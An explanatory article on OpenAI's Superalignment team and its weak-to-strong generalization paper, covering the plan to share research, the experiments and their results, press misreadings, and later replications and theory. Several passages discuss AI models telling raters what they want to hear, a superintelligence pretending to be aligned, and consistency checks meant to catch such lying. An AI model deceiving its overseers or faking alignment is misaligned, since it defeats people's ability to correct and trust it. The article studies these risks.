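# OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization paper and its stated plan to share Superalignment research

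## What OpenAI said it would share, and what it released in December 2023

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and for the research team that worked on it from July 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in a post titled *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, wrote the post and led the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team released its first paper that December. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the following May, and sources told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power.

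In the founding post, OpenAI also said it planned to share the team's results with the rest of the field. The wording is loose, so whether OpenAI carried out the plan depends largely on interpretation.

### Why the team expected current methods to fail

A language model begins as a pretrained or "base" model, which is trained to continue text but does not readily follow instructions. Developers then finetune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The main method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Because people cannot read every answer, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

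RLHF depends on the judgment of human raters. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike told Daniel Filan that RLHF assumes humans understand in detail what the system is doing. He said it reinforces what the rater thinks is true, so a model can learn to tell people what they want to hear. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, gives the standard example. If a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, a rater cannot tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. Hiring more raters does not help much if they all miss the same flaw. In July 2023 this was still a forecast, though Leike said it was widely shared.

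Sutskever and Leike did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, align that, and then run it on large amounts of compute to work out the rest. They announced five strands of work towards aligning that first system:

- Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In Leike's example one model writes code, another writes a critique that points to a bug, and the human only has to confirm that the bug is real. Filan objected that training might just as well produce critiques that sound good and are wrong. Leike accepted this as one of the key things to find out.
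- Generalization concerns the tasks people cannot check, and whether a model that learned from supervised tasks behaves as intended on the others. Leike had originally meant to avoid relying on this, because neural networks do it unreliably and researchers understand it poorly. Collin Burns led the new effort.
- Robustness, in the announcement's sense, is an automated search for problematic behaviour.
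- Automated interpretability is a similar search inside the model. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in the much smaller GPT-2, although Leike conceded that the explanations generally were not very good.
- Adversarial testing means training misaligned models on purpose to see whether the other methods catch them. Leike suggested harmless goals for such models, for instance getting a person to say a certain catchphrase.

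This was a broad programme for a small team, which Leike put at about 20 people in July 2023 and perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

### The sharing statement

In a single sentence about sharing its Superalignment research, OpenAI wrote, "We plan to share the fruits of this effort broadly," and described contributing to the "alignment and safety of non-OpenAI models" as an important part of its work. OpenAI did not specify a date, a number of papers or a format, and it did not say how it would decide what to withhold.

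The wording commits OpenAI to little. A plan is weaker than a promise because a company can change it without breaking a commitment. "Broadly" describes the audience, so a company that publishes half its results to the whole world has still shared them broadly. "Fruits" most naturally means successful results, and may or may not include the dead ends, which other laboratories would often be glad to know about. The part about other developers' models is the most demanding, because it implies that those developers can use the research. To make its model safer, another company needs a method it can apply, or at least a finding it can check, rather than just an announcement.

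In *Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, OpenAI said it was "committed to openly sharing our alignment research when it's safe to do so", according to a copy posted on LessWrong as *OpenAI's alignment plans*. It said it wanted to be transparent about how well its techniques worked, and wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence to use the best ones available. The July 2023 announcement described sharing as a plan rather than a commitment, and included no exception for safety. This difference in wording matters little, because OpenAI did not withdraw the earlier commitment in the July announcement, and a safety exception applied at its own discretion leaves it about as free to withhold research as a plan does.

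Other remarks in the July 2023 announcement point towards fuller sharing. OpenAI wrote that it planned to say more about its roadmap in the future, again without giving a date. In a footnote, it explained that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, so a solution it kept to itself would not count. If OpenAI did not reach very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let "us and the community plan appropriately", which would require sharing disappointing findings too. However, the footnote is about the end of the project and does not commit OpenAI to publishing along the way.

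Leike went further in an interview with Filan, saying that OpenAI wrote so much about its thinking on alignment because "the public really deserves to know how well we're doing" and what the plan is. Leike also wanted criticism of the plan, and wanted other groups to be able to copy it if they thought it was good. Earlier in the interview, Filan had asked what would happen if the team had not met its goal after four years. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable for that goal. Leike also thought that AI labs need independent auditors because they can far too easily convince themselves that their own systems are safe.

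These are the strongest statements about openness from anyone on the team. Leike, one of its two leaders, made them in an interview, and they were not company policy. The report of failure he had in mind would be due in mid-2027, when the team's four years run out, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

### The release of 14 December 2023

OpenAI released its first Superalignment results on 14 December 2023, a little over five months after the announcement. The paper by Burns and colleagues reports that large models trained on a much smaller model's imperfect labels tend to outperform the small model. OpenAI also published a blog post for a general audience, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), and open-source code for running similar experiments. It announced a $10 million programme of research grants in *Superalignment Fast Grants*.

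OpenAI shared findings in the paper and the post, and said plainly that its simple method did not yet work on ChatGPT preference data, the kind of data that matters most for RLHF. Releasing the code contributes to its stated aim of helping other developers. The grants pay for outside research, which may well help the safety of models elsewhere, but funding that research does not share OpenAI's own results.

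All of the research in the release came from one of the five strands, and the other four were left for later publications. The paper's first page describes it as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team".

The paper also partly delivered the roadmap. Appendix G of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes how the work fits into a four-step plan for aligning superintelligence, which the researchers call "a work in progress". Once a model can automate machine learning research, and alignment research in particular, the team would aim to align it well enough to do that work safely. They would align it using their most scalable techniques, including RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. They would then check the result with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability. Finally, the model would use a large amount of compute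 to research how to align vastly smarter systems, and the process would repeat from there.

Most of this restates the July announcement with more detail, and the appendix credits Leike and Sutskever with the plan. The paper's method belongs to the second step, where RLHF is unlikely to be enough because the first model able to do alignment research will probably be superhuman in some important respects. The researchers name capabilities they might try to elicit from such a model, such as judging whether a statement is true or whether code has a hidden backdoor. If the capability proved robust, they could turn it into a reward model and train other systems against it. If it did not, people might still use the model as an oracle, questioning it by hand and using the answers to look for a better approach.

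The most useful part of the appendix is a list of assumptions, because it tells a critic where the plan could break:

- Pretrained models are highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of their own, and so do not start out deceptive.
- The concepts the team draws out of a model either stand up to heavy optimization or do not need to.
- A concept such as honesty exists in the superhuman model in a form that people would endorse and that training can reach.
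- Somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough before superintelligence for people to use them to finish the work.
- Moderately superhuman models are good enough for the job. The illustrative limit is a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute, or a factor of ten thousand, between the weak side and the strong side.
- Nobody has to settle the philosophy of human values first.

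The researchers add that they do not think these assumptions are necessarily valid by default. This is more candid than the July post, and it is close to what Leike told Filan the public should have.

The four steps are only a partial roadmap. They include no dates, milestones, or division of people or compute among the strands. They also leave out training misaligned models on purpose, which was all that adversarial testing consisted of as described in July. Leike gave a timetable in the earlier interview, where he hoped to know within about two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it within three.

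After the paper came out, Leike published a post on a personal blog, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which lists several ways to combine the two approaches. One is to collect human preferences with AI assistance and then use weak-to-strong training to turn them into a stronger reward model. Leike wrote that using weak-to-strong generalization on questions nobody can check takes a "leap of faith", and that a superhuman model would probably detect when people were taking it. Leike was "not a fan" of doing so and preferred to use the method to check models that the team had trained in other ways. The techniques were meant for models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, a figure Leike called a rough educated guess. Superintelligence might begin at more than ten, and the automated researcher would have to cover the range in between.

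OpenAI said more about its roadmap in the appendix and this post, as it had planned to. It explained the reasoning in some depth but did not give a schedule.

### How to judge whether OpenAI kept to the plan

Since the sharing statement has no standard built into it, any test has to come from its separate parts and from what OpenAI said around it. Four questions seem fair:

1. Did OpenAI publish the team's findings? This is the least that sharing "the fruits" can mean.
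2. Could outsiders reuse them? The aim of making other developers' models safer depends on it.
3. Did the publications cover the work the team had announced? "This effort" was five strands, and the December paper came from one.
4. Did publication continue? OpenAI described a four-year effort, and one release in its first half-year could be a beginning or an exception.

Even good answers to all four questions would not show what proportion of the team's work OpenAI shared. A list of papers shows how much the team published, but only OpenAI knows the total. If a team published five projects, its public record would be the same whether it had finished six or thirty.

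OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its alignment research does not become a paper. In *Hello World*, the introductory post of its alignment research blog, the company describes the blog as a place for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper, and for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". The post is about OpenAI's alignment research in general, so it cannot show how much work the Superalignment team left unpublished.

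Leike's AXRP interview with Filan includes examples of the kind of findings that may go unpublished. Leike mentioned a few preliminary experiments in which people who could not code tried to find faults in programs with an AI assistant's help, and did not know what to ask it. He also said that the team had tried "a whole bunch" to get GPT-4 to do alignment research and found it not very useful. Both findings concern the team's central plan, but each took up only a sentence or two of a long conversation. When a line of research has no paper, an outsider cannot tell whether the team never did the work, found nothing worth writing up, or found something that OpenAI preferred to keep private.

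## What the paper tested and found

In 2023 nobody could test how well people supervise a superhuman model, because no such model existed. The Superalignment team instead had a small language model, standing in for the human, supervise a much larger one, standing in for the superhuman system. The tasks have known answers, so researchers can measure how well the larger model avoids repeating its supervisor's mistakes.

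The approach relies on what the larger model has already learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to point the model to the right task, not teach it anything new.

### The design

Each experiment has four steps:

1. The team finetunes a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
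2. The supervisor labels a second set of examples, and gets some of them wrong.
3. The team finetunes a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those imperfect labels.
4. For comparison, the team finetunes the same larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

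Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. PGR does not show how big the gap was. A student that scores 62%, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 64%, also gets 0.5.

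All the language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The family does not include OpenAI's released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so "GPT-2-level" in the paper means a small model from the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

The team held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing its methods, which guards against tuning a method until it happens to work. On the remaining tasks, the researchers repeatedly checked their progress against the correct answers, something a developer with a superhuman model could not do.

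### Results in three settings

The first setting was 22 public language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and logical inference. The team turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Plain finetuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size. The rise with student size is more encouraging, because the worry is that students will keep becoming more capable while their human supervisors do not.

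*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists the 22 datasets but replaces their names with shuffled numbers in the plots, "for confidentiality". Readers can see that the method failed on some datasets but can't tell which ones.

The second setting was chess. The models saw the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next move. With the smallest supervisors PGR was close to zero, and with a small gap between supervisor and student it could pass 40%. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model with no finetuning at all, so the weak labels had done harm. (GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players, which makes the untrained model hard to beat.)

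In a method the researchers call bootstrapping, the weakest model labels chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes up to the final student. This is a small version of the plan to have one generation of aligned AI help align the next. Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the larger students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in the third setting.

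The third setting was reward modelling, on the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Plain finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

The team also tried training the student to continue the conversations in the preference data before training it on the weak labels, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This generative finetuning raised PGR here by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. However, some of those answers may have come from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned some good behaviour that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

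Of the three settings, reward modelling is the closest to how developers align models, and it has the worst results. The experiments also leave out the next step, training a language model against the reward model, which tends to expose the reward model's flaws. Leike wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team had not yet studied how robust a reward model trained with weak supervision would be.

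### The confidence loss

The best result on the language tasks came from the auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary finetuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a weak label, including when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

- f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes.
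- f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, which serves as the weak label.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to a firm answer: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and otherwise 0.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target.
- α is the weight on the student's own answer. It climbs from 0 during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

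Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 chance of being true, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Plain finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer.

The loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a higher starting point in its introduction, about half of the gap for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, so the improvement looks much smaller in that comparison, though still large. The loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small, and on some datasets it did not help or made performance worse.

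The formula also has two weaknesses. First, the team set the threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch were yes, which relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are yes. The researchers say this is only practical when there are few possible answers, so the loss can't be applied directly to chess moves or free text. Second, the added term rewards confidence whether or not the student is right. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, by Osooli, Batool and colleagues, warns that strong models can become confidently wrong where the weak teacher has blind spots.

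The team also published results that its plan to share "the fruits" of its work did not necessarily cover. An appendix describes about ten other ideas, most of which gave little or no improvement. They include stronger regularization, updating only a small part of the model's weights, rephrasing the questions, and loss functions designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. The researchers say they did not tune every method properly, so some may still work.

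### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited weak labels and enough training, a student should end up as a copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. The team saw the beginnings of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell during its first pass through the training data. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, because the student was learning the pattern of its supervisor's errors and could do so from examples it had seen only once.

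The researchers measured the damage from training too long by using the correct answers to choose when to stop, which nobody could do in the real case. This gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end on the language tasks, and about 5 points higher in reward modelling. Combined with generative finetuning, it raised the reward modelling PGR to about 30% to 40%. The theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly suggest starting with a good supervisor and not training the student on the supervisor's labels for too long.

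More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to learn them. Even a student that does copy may have learned something useful from the weak labels. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on correct labels for a subset of the language tasks. Its accuracy averaged 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, so weak training had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. Full finetuning on correct labels averaged 82%.

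### How OpenAI and the press described the results

OpenAI's blog post *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* opens with a stronger claim than the paper makes. It says that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT‑4's capabilities", reaching close to GPT-3.5-level performance. The opening doesn't mention that this refers to the language tasks with the confidence loss. Later, the post places the result "somewhere between GPT‑3 and GPT‑3.5" and says "much" of GPT-4's capabilities rather than "most".

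"Most" is defensible if it means nearly 80% of the gap on yes-or-no questions. But if a student can recover that much and still perform no better than GPT-3.5, these benchmarks don't distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 very well, and the remaining 20% may include much of GPT-4's added value.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes its methods as proofs of concept and does not recommend deploying them. It also concludes that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without more work. The version for ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, replaces "will likely" with "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments used small models, not humans, as supervisors.

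MIT Technology Review reported that on the language tasks GPT-4 did "20% to 70% better" than the GPT-2 model that supervised it. The article is still available as a repost, AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to*, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* quotes the same figure. The figure is almost certainly a misreading of PGR. Guessing scores 50% on these tasks, so a gain of 70 percentage points is impossible, and a relative gain of 70% would take any supervisor above 59% past a perfect score. But 20% and 70% fit the paper's results well as shares of the gap recovered. In the invented example above, the student recovers 50% of the gap but is only 25% better than its supervisor. The article also wrongly names GPT-2 itself as the supervisor.

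### Does the analogy hold?

The researchers themselves raised two of the most serious objections. One is that the pretraining data may already contain the answers. GPT-4 was probably trained on many simple science questions like those in the test sets, so the weak labels might only bring out something people had already written down. But a superhuman model's most important knowledge would not be in any human text.

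The prompting experiments make this worry more serious. On seven language tasks, the team put five solved examples in the prompt and did no finetuning. For the largest models, this prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks, so their knowledge was fairly easy to elicit. Eliciting it was not trivial, though, because the models did worse when a weak supervisor supplied the five answers, and finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat prompting with weak labels.

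To test the objection more directly, the researchers ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%, and the larger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, or about 42%. The students had seen no classification labels before the experiment, so the effect does not depend on having already seen the answers. But people classify photographs well, so this test cannot show whether weak labels would bring out knowledge that no human has.

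The second objection is that future models may imitate their supervisors much more easily. Human errors fill the text that language models train on, whereas a small model's errors are odd and the student has had no reason to learn them. In an extreme test, the team added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

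Other experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* support the same conclusion. When the wrong labels were random, the student learned to ignore them. When the labels contained just as many errors but the student could easily predict those errors, it barely improved on its supervisor. People's mistakes are closer to the predictable kind, because people tend to be right about easy cases and wrong about hard ones. The team tested a version of this by training models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. On hard puzzles, these models did about as well as untrained models, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, though, large models often did well after training on easy examples alone. This evidence, from the paper's appendices, is the most damaging to the analogy.

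A November 2025 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, is also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and takes both objections further. Its writer expects that as the gap between student and teacher grows, the student will at some point learn to mimic the teacher, regardless of the results over the range OpenAI tested. The writer also argues that if the method works by bringing out behaviour that was in the pretraining data, its ceiling should be roughly the best human performance in that data, though a network's built-in tendencies might carry it somewhat further.

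Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher at the University of Stuttgart, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-2 might be too dumb to be a good teacher and wondered what would happen with GPT-3. The experiments largely answer this, because the team varied the supervisor's size across most of the range. Better supervisors helped on language tasks and chess but made little difference in reward modelling. GPT-2's tendency to give nonsensical answers also matters less than it seems, because the supervisors on the language tasks only chose between two options, which they had been trained to do on correct labels.

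Hagendorff's other point, that a superintelligence might pretend to be aligned and might have abilities researchers don't know about, is harder to answer. The experiments don't address this, and the team's plan assumes that base models do not start out deceptive. Leike's answer in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* is to run many consistency checks, such as asking the same question in different ways or comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. A model that passes them all is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each new check makes lying harder. This works only if developers can tell how capable a liar their model could be, which unknown abilities would make difficult.

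The analogy may also confuse competence with values. In the experiments, a student that departs from its supervisor's labels and scores higher has corrected a mistake. A superhuman model that departs from human ratings may be correcting a mistake or overriding a preference, and people would have no answer key to determine which. If people knew they were rating at random, they would do better to stop and train the model to follow instructions on tasks they can check. The objection is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether some code has a security hole, and these are among the team's main proposed uses. It applies fully to preference data. The reward-modelling experiments counted whatever the human rater had chosen as correct, so they could not have shown a model improving on human judgment.

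Training a large model on a small model's labels is not an alignment technique, and OpenAI did not intend to align a superintelligence that way. The small model is there so that researchers can run the experiment, and Leike wrote that the supervision would eventually come from humans. The techniques added to this setup are the confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative finetuning. They get more capability out of a model when good labels are scarce, which is useful whether or not the model is safe, so it is fair to question whether they are alignment techniques either. The 2025 post's writer considers the work relevant to alignment because accurate labels for human values are clearly lacking, but does not think that solving this problem would necessarily solve alignment. The writer also contacted one of the paper's authors, who indicated that they had not been working on the method because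 it sometimes fails.

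## What outside researchers could reuse, and what they found

OpenAI released its code "to make it easy to get started" with weak-to-strong experiments, according to its blog post *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The release is enough to start experimenting but not really enough to reproduce the paper.

The code repository for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* contains a new implementation of the setup for yes-or-no questions. The user picks a dataset, a weak model, a strong model and a loss function, with the confidence loss as one option. The sample command uses one of OpenAI's openly available GPT-2 models to supervise a slightly larger one on science questions, and it can run on a single rented graphics card. A separate folder has code for the image experiment with AlexNet and DINO. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell all of the code.

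Five members of the team wrote the code. They warn in a notice that it is "not well tested" and that its settings differ from the paper's. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results if the gap between the models is large and the user repeats the run with several random seeds. A failed replication is therefore hard to interpret, because the cause could be the settings, a bug, the choice of models or a mistake in the paper.

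OpenAI kept the GPT-4-family base models and the ChatGPT preference data, which the paper calls "proprietary".

| Result in the paper | What OpenAI released | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Students beat their supervisors on 22 language datasets | Code (the datasets were already public) | Whether it happens with open models, but not OpenAI's scores |
| The confidence loss recovers nearly 80% of the gap | Code for the loss | Its effect on open models, but not on GPT-4 |
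| Chess puzzles | No code (the puzzles were already public) | A similar experiment, if they wrote the code themselves |
| Reward modelling recovers about 10% of the gap | No data | A similar experiment on public preference data |
| AlexNet supervises DINO on images | Separate code | The whole experiment, since the models and images are public |

Outsiders could therefore only approximate the two results that matter most for the paper's argument, the success with the confidence loss and the failure on preference data. Nobody could have expected OpenAI to publish GPT-4, but the company could probably have named the datasets that its plots identify by shuffled numbers without revealing much. Outsiders could then have compared their results with OpenAI's on each dataset.

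The idea was much easier to reuse than the results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that the setup works with any pair of models and any task that has correct answers, and that it needs neither human raters nor an expensive frontier model. The team also published a long list of open problems, including testing weakly supervised reward models under reinforcement learning and having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

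The paper also passed peer review at ICML 2024, where it was selected for an oral presentation, which only a small minority of accepted papers receive. Reviewers could judge the paper's design and reasoning, but they could not rerun the experiments that used models only OpenAI had.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds and studies open language models, ran the closest thing to a replication, with code based partly on OpenAI's. Its interpretability team used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The team trained them on the paper's language datasets and a few others. All the models were almost perfect on four datasets, which left 21 with a performance gap between the weak and strong models to recover.

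The student beat its supervisor on all 21. EleutherAI chose when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels, so it did not rely on correct answers that a real supervisor would lack. The result is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on anything specific to GPT-4.

The team then tried to improve on plain finetuning:

- In "strong-to-strong" training, the student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learns from the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.
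- The confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).
- Two other loss functions did no better. One penalises the student for being unsure, and the other trains it only on examples it is unsure about.
- Probes of the student's activations did worse than plain finetuning overall. EleutherAI used them to answer the questions directly, to relabel the training data, and to throw out the 10% of examples where they disagreed most with the weak labels.

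None of these methods clearly beat plain finetuning. EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

This does not contradict OpenAI's result for the confidence loss, because the loss helped most when the gap between the models was very large. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which by EleutherAI's rule of thumb means roughly 250 times as much training compute. OpenAI's models spanned a factor of ten million. EleutherAI marked where its own experiment would fall on OpenAI's plot and found that the loss made little difference there either. The replication supports the paper over the range of gaps that both tested, but it did not cover the larger gaps where OpenAI got its most impressive result.

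EleutherAI also offers a possible explanation for the effect. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the correct one, because the flawed rule produced them. But pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favor of the correct rule, and a limited amount of training does not overturn it. EleutherAI notes that someone still has to verify that a model has generalized as intended, which takes a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

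### Questions the paper left open

The paper's open problems include how much the supervisor's errors matter and what makes a concept easy to elicit. Theorists have since studied both in simplified models, where they can prove when a student will succeed.

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a supervisor whose labels are barely better than coin flips and a student capable of copying it exactly. They assumed that both models are linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, and that the feature that determines the right answer stands out more in the student's inputs than in the supervisor's. They proved that as the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but it ends up guessing if it has too few. With enough labels, their slight signal adds up along the one direction that determines the right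 answer, while their errors spread thinly over a huge number of others.

Wu and Sahai's result seems to conflict with the OpenAI team's warning that unlimited weak labels would turn the student into a copy of its supervisor. But their student always has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so it can fit every weak label and still behave differently from its supervisor on new inputs. The result is more encouraging for very noisy supervisors than for human ones, whose mistakes are more predictable.

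Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what pretraining contributes. In their model the correct answer to an input x is f(v\*·x), where v\* is a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions, and the student has to turn its own direction w towards v\*. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most, and they assume that this direction is close enough to v\* to be useful. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to v\*. For a student that starts close enough, they proved that

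⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

L is the student's average error measured against the weak labels. The left side measures how strongly training pushes the student towards the truth. On the right, μ is how steeply the error rises as the student moves away from the truth, and φ is a limit on the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. The right side is positive when the student is more than φ/μ from the truth. Training on weak labels therefore pulls the student towards the truth until it gets about that close, after which the bias from the supervisor's mistakes can outweigh this pull. This fits the pattern in OpenAI's experiments, where accuracy often rose and then fell.

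The proof requires the student to start very close, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the function f, although in simulations a student could start about 50 degrees away.

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on a one-billion-parameter model's labels for public data about helpful and harmless answers. Only later snapshots outperformed this smaller model, and the gains then levelled off. OpenAI did not report a similar experiment, and outsiders could run this one only because the developers of Pythia and OLMo had published intermediate versions of their models.

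Snapshots did best when a linear probe could most easily read the right answer from the model's activations. On one dataset, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in Pythia's results. This partly answers what makes a concept easy to elicit, but the test favours that answer because Yao and colleagues froze the student's main network and trained only a linear layer on top. A student could hardly succeed unless the answer was already easy to read linearly. They also call pretraining an "essential prerequisite" in the abstract, which is too strong, since they later acknowledge that other theorists have found weak-to-strong generalization in some models without any pretraining.

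Full finetuning also changes the student's internal features and could damage its other abilities. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed this for small two-layer networks. They assume the true reward is a sum of separate tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. The student's pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is specialised in one task and already very accurate at it.

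Awano and Suzuki proved that, however large the full input is, the student can find the right direction from a number of examples that grows with s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the small subspace. The student also keeps its features for the other tasks if those tasks have more neurons than the target task. Ordinary finetuning on the true reward for the target task erases features that resemble the target's.

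The comparison somewhat favors weak-to-strong training. The student trains on inputs drawn almost entirely from the relevant subspace, and the algorithm transforms the supervisor's scores before using them. Ordinary finetuning has neither advantage, so the benefit may have little to do with having a weak supervisor. The theorem explains how a model might draw on some of what it learned in pretraining without forgetting the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task, which was the striking part of OpenAI's result.

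### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most ambitious reuse came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a study in which copies of Anthropic's model Claude tried to find better weak-to-strong methods by themselves. The Superalignment team's central goal had been to build an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic tested one on the team's first research problem.

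*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using public data. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The models and data differed from OpenAI's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but OpenAI had also found that preference data gave poor results. The low PGR gives some independent support to OpenAI's finding, which outsiders could not check directly.

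Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that scored its predictions. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and let it choose its own experiments. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000. Without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

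One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts by finding a direction inside the student that seems to separate good answers from bad ones, without using any labels. Training then favours examples where this signal agrees with the weak supervisor. Finally, the method adjusts the student to make confident judgments that stay the same when the two answers swap places. Collin Burns and others had published the technique used in the first step before the OpenAI paper. The last step follows a suggestion in that paper, which lists consistency as something researchers could measure without correct answers.

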